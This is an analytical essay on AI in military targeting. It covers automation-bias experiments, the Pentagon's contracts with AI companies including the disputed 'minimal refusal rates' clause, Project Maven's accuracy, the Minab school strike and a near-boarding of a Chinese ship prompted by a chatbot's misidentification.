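A person is supposed to review the model's advice, but that safeguard fails if the reviewer has automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The crews' habit of relying on the automatic settings made the accidents more likely. Distrust can also be deadly. In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

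*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw an aircraft for a few seconds and decided whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People who knew least about AI changed their answers after its advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among those who knew a little more, then fell to 16% among those who knew the most. People seem to trust AI more once they know a little about it, then grow more careful as they learn more. Switching isn't always a mistake, though, and many participants had good reason to take advice, since they averaged 2.65 right answers out of five in practice rounds, barely better than tossing a coin.

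Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%. The cadets had done better at the task during practice, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

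This is good news for the military, and it weakens any version of Khlaaf's argument that assumes soldiers simply do what the machine tells them. It is less reassuring about safety. If the cadet were the system's only safeguard, an 8.3% failure rate would meet only the lowest Safety Integrity Level, and the upper end of the margin of error (4.4% to 12.1%) would not meet any. The 8.3% also leaves out cadets who made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice, so it understates how many of the AI's errors got through.

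Both groups also seemed to reject correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is probably misleading and may not show that distrust is the bigger problem. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their totals closely match what they would have got by counting every easy round with AI advice. If they did count every such round, many of the "rejections" came from people whose first answer was already right.

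The experiment's conditions also favored human judgment more than those in a targeting cell probably would. Participants gave an answer before they saw the AI's advice, whereas operators of a system that proposes targets see its answer first. Participants could also check the easier images against a guide, and the AI gave no reasons for its advice. A language model can give fluent reasons, and Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that some kinds of explanation increase misplaced trust. Better models may not prevent these errors. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more of them when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

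Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as having "undergone extensive testing and training" as when they said it was still being tested. In the experiment, the description had no connection to whether the advice was right, though Kahn and colleagues consider the cadets' response sensible, and in real life it would be. An officer trained to trust well-tested systems relies on whoever vouches for the tests. According to Khlaaf, the company selling the model does this under the Pentagon's contracts.

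## What the record of military use shows

### The contracts

In July 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes for the Pentagon. The terms were mostly secret until 2026, when The Intercept sued and obtained more than 400 pages of documents. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes tools for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". The companies also agreed to brief the Pentagon on their models, and the Pentagon could brief them on its missions and plans.

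The Pentagon then wanted the models on its classified networks. Anthropic refused to sign unless the contract banned domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval. In response, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and banned the government from using its services, but a federal judge overturned the decision in August 2026. OpenAI signed on 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. OpenAI's new terms allow its engineers to work inside combatant commands, the headquarters that run American wars.

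OpenAI says its agreement excludes mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* interprets the deal as allowing whatever the government deems legal. OpenAI has published only extracts, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* examined one extract, a clause that begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and covers only "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance. A lawyer could read the clause as prohibiting more than the law does, or only what the law already prohibits. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, called such language "no guardrail at all", though he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

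Khlaaf's charge that OpenAI puts legality before safety fits this contract better than the 2024 policy. The three exclusions concern whom the military watches and whether a person makes the decision, and they don't limit how often a model may be wrong. If a model mistakes a foreign civilian for a fighter and an officer approves the strike, none of the exclusions clearly applies. But the government blacked out the February sections on oversight and testing, and either could contain an accuracy requirement.

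The documents also started a dispute about refusals. One version of OpenAI's contract, labeled P00003, called for models that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept had requested only final documents, and this one wasn't marked as a draft. A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI had agreed to P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not the final version. OpenAI says that it rejected the wording and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. Neither gave The Intercept the final text.

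Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for those models. Khlaaf thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards", which may go too far. ChatGPT refuses to help prioritize airstrikes, so an army that wanted such help would need a model that refuses less often, but that model could still have other safeguards. Refusing less often doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate, but it could if the Pentagon counted "I don't know" as a refusal, because reducing refusals could then lead the model to guess.

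In another clause, the four companies agreed to provide "risk forecasting", or predictions of the dangers of future models. Khlaaf objected to the conflict of interest, and said that the labs' forecasts so far have had little evidence behind them and tend to feature risks that benefit the labs, such as an arms race or a threat to human existence. She also called letting labs decide questions of life and death a "subversion of democratic processes".

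Under the clause, the companies are asked only to help the Pentagon understand risks, not to decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf's objection would be much stronger if the Pentagon had little other evidence, and there is some sign that this is the case. A Pentagon official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the department had recently integrated a Google Gemini model within four days of its commercial release. Unless testers had the model earlier, they could hardly have run thousands of realistic trials for each military task.

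### Older targeting systems

Most of the record of AI in targeting comes from systems that aren't language models. In Gaza, Israel used Lavender, which rated people by how likely they were to be militants, and Gospel, which recommended buildings to strike. Neither is a foundation model, as Khlaaf noted in a 2024 paper, so their use can't show how often an LLM would invent or misidentify a target. But it shows that an army at war will build target lists from software's recommendations, so an LLM's mistakes could also end up in such lists.

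Israeli forces also used LLMs in Gaza to translate intercepted Arabic. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf cited an Associated Press investigation that described a model confusing a word for "payment" with "payload". The error put people on a target list, but someone caught it. The example shows that LLM errors can reach a target list, but also that human review sometimes catches them.

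The American record goes back to Project Maven, a Pentagon program whose software looks for people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage and satellite images. Pentagon data from 2024 provide the comparison with human analysts that Khlaaf's original warning lacked. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, so the software made about 2.5 times as many mistakes. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%.

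Khlaaf overstated these results slightly in PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), where she put Maven's average accuracy as low as 50% and compared it to flipping a coin. Maven has to tell tanks from trucks, trees and a dozen other things, so random guessing would be right much less than half the time. The figures also come from image recognition in 2024, so they don't measure how accurate a language model is in 2026. She gave a more useful example in the same interview of an Air Force targeting model that the service believed was 90% accurate but was only 25% accurate in practice.

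In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined US strikes in Somalia for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. The study found more civilian harm after Maven arrived there in December 2017, and no evidence that Maven had reduced harm. That undermines the claim that AI makes war more precise, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that used Maven is classified, and the official who led its integration called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars, so loose rules could have led to more civilian deaths even without Maven.

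One case in the same investigation shows how accurate software can contribute to a bad strike. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men. A third, a farm worker named Barakat, lost his right arm. He said they had been driving home from work at an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, people misjudged who was in a vehicle that Maven had correctly detected.

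### Language models in the Iran war

Anthropic's Claude has the best-documented role of any language model in the 2026 war. Defense One (2026) describes it as part of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform that grew out of Project Maven. In March, the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used Anthropic's models for tasks including "target identification", despite Hegseth's ban.

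Accounts differ on how much Claude contributed to choosing targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role in which Claude scans and summarizes documents, while the wider Maven system can suggest and rank targets. Senior officials told reporters that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. But Claude may have contributed a great deal or almost nothing to any given Maven target, and none of these accounts gives an error rate for Claude's part of the work.

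### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, an American strike hit Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead, most of them children, range from about 150 to 175.

The United States had classified the building as a naval facility years earlier. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so commanders never saw the note. Officials reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

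In March, Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, blamed the people who built and checked the target list. Reviewers had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, and an internet search would have shown the school was there. Albergotti argued that AI probably would not have made this mistake.

In a September investigation, Bloomberg attributed a larger role to AI, drawing on sources that included officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) summarizes the findings as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI, though its headline mentions only AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted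 Minab Strike* (2026).

These accounts are compatible. People misclassified the building long before the war, Maven may have turned their mistake into a recommendation, and an understaffed command may then have accepted it without enough checking. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI didn't necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify such failures.

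It is still unclear whether a language model had anything to do with the strike. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools were used in it, he said he didn't know. It is also unclear whether the strike would have happened without AI. Earlier reviewers had repeatedly missed the error, which suggests the strike might have happened anyway, but a slower campaign would have left more time to check each target. As of October, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

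Khlaaf hasn't claimed that AI caused the strike. She told Democracy Now! that the cause was "still unclear", and complained that militaries use AI to "launder accountability". On PBS she said Centcom had admitted, in connection with a 2024 strike in Iraq, that it didn't know whether AI had recommended some of its strikes. She said recording this would be "quite a trivial engineering feature". She is right to insist on a record, even though it wouldn't make the software more accurate. Without one, investigators may be unable to tell whether a bad strike began with a person or a machine, and nobody can calculate the error rate her argument depends on.

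Centcom responded by tightening its procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. If language models do some of that checking and catch outdated entries, they will have made operations more precise, a result Khlaaf ruled out by saying "can only."

### The Chinese ship

In the clearest reported case of an LLM's mistake nearly leading to the use of force, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East in spring 2026, during the Iran war. An intelligence report circulating in the military had warned that the vessel was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two sources told CNN that armed personnel planned to board the ship, and two others said that military planes were already in the air. The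 military called off the operation after officials found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, presents this as a more realistic danger than rogue AI. The article relies on a CNN story that cites four anonymous sources, one of whom said the intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The headline's claim is therefore one source's judgment. Centcom did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying. Boarding the ship would have been a serious provocation, but China might have responded with only a protest.

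If CNN's sources are right, the case supports most of Khlaaf's argument. A model got a fact wrong, an analyst passed it on, and other people began preparing to use force because of it. The case also counts against Khlaaf's words "can only", since someone found the error and nobody was hurt. But they found it late, and a less alarming report might have received less scrutiny.

### How mistakes travel

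To explain how such errors might spread, Khlaaf's institute and Airwars released an illustrated story in July 2026. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* follows an attack through six stages:

1. **Sensor and data:** an army collects satellite images, phone records and other data.
2. **Surveillance:** software watches a place or person and flags anything unusual.
3. **Intelligence and identification:** analysts and software work out who the person is and whether they are a threat.
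4. **Selection:** the army chooses the target.
5. **Strike:** the army attacks.
6. **Post-strike assessment:** the army judges what the attack did.

The story is fictional, though Airwars says that armies use the technologies in it. Software flags trucks at a disused community center, and the army begins tracking every phone that enters. One phone sends a text in a regional dialect. An LLM translates it as "launching soon", and no human translator is available. A second system matches the phone to a man named Christo and gives him a risk score of seven out of ten, just enough to classify him as an enemy fighter. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the score.

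This example shows how small a part an LLM might play, though it is invented and so isn't evidence that such cases happen, or how often. LLMs translate messages and social media posts, while other kinds of software detect the trucks and calculate the score. But the translation triggers the emergency and leaves the analyst only three minutes.

A chain of steps is less reliable than each step alone. If four steps are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all four are right about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). If reviewers catch half the mistakes at each step, that rises to about 90%.

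Real errors often aren't independent. Suppose all four steps rely on the same outdated database, and it causes errors in all of them in the same 5% of cases. The chain is then right 95% of the time rather than 81%. But when it fails, the results of all four steps are consistent, so a reviewer who compares them will find nothing suspicious. Something similar may have happened at Minab, where several reviews left the same entry in place.

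### The military's defense

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, says that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", while AI does in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, says that faster analysis has made new kinds of missions possible, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). He has also said that people must be confident that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend", according to the Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026).

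One can reasonably argue that military AI could save civilians, because software can read more documents than any team of analysts and might notice the business listing that shows a target is now a school. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which have some horrific accidents but, by his account, far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. Researchers can compare self-driving cars with human drivers using records of miles and crashes, but the military has published nothing similar for AI-assisted strikes. Albergotti also warns that automation could "make deadly errors at scale".

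In response to Cooper, Khlaaf argues that a person can make the final decision without really checking it. She said in the AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* that "human-in-the-loop" is "not always a meaningful mitigation". Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September.

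Under the plans Khlaaf described on PBS, a reviewer might have very little time to check each target. The military hopes Maven will eventually help it select 1,000 targets an hour, and claims that a team of 20 can do work that once took 2,000 people. If those 20 people split the review of 1,000 targets an hour equally, each would have 72 seconds per target. The West Point cadets mostly resisted bad advice about a single aircraft, but they didn't have to decide whether to kill people 50 times an hour.

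In a comment published by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf calls speed "really a cover for indiscriminate targeting". "Cover" implies that armies want speed to hide carelessness, and the public record doesn't establish that motive. Her practical point doesn't depend on it. She argues that a fast system with a high error rate will produce many wrong targets, and that nominal human approval makes each one look carefully chosen.

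An army could instead use the time AI saves to check its targets more carefully. According to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, in the months before Minab the Pentagon gutted the office responsible for protecting civilians.
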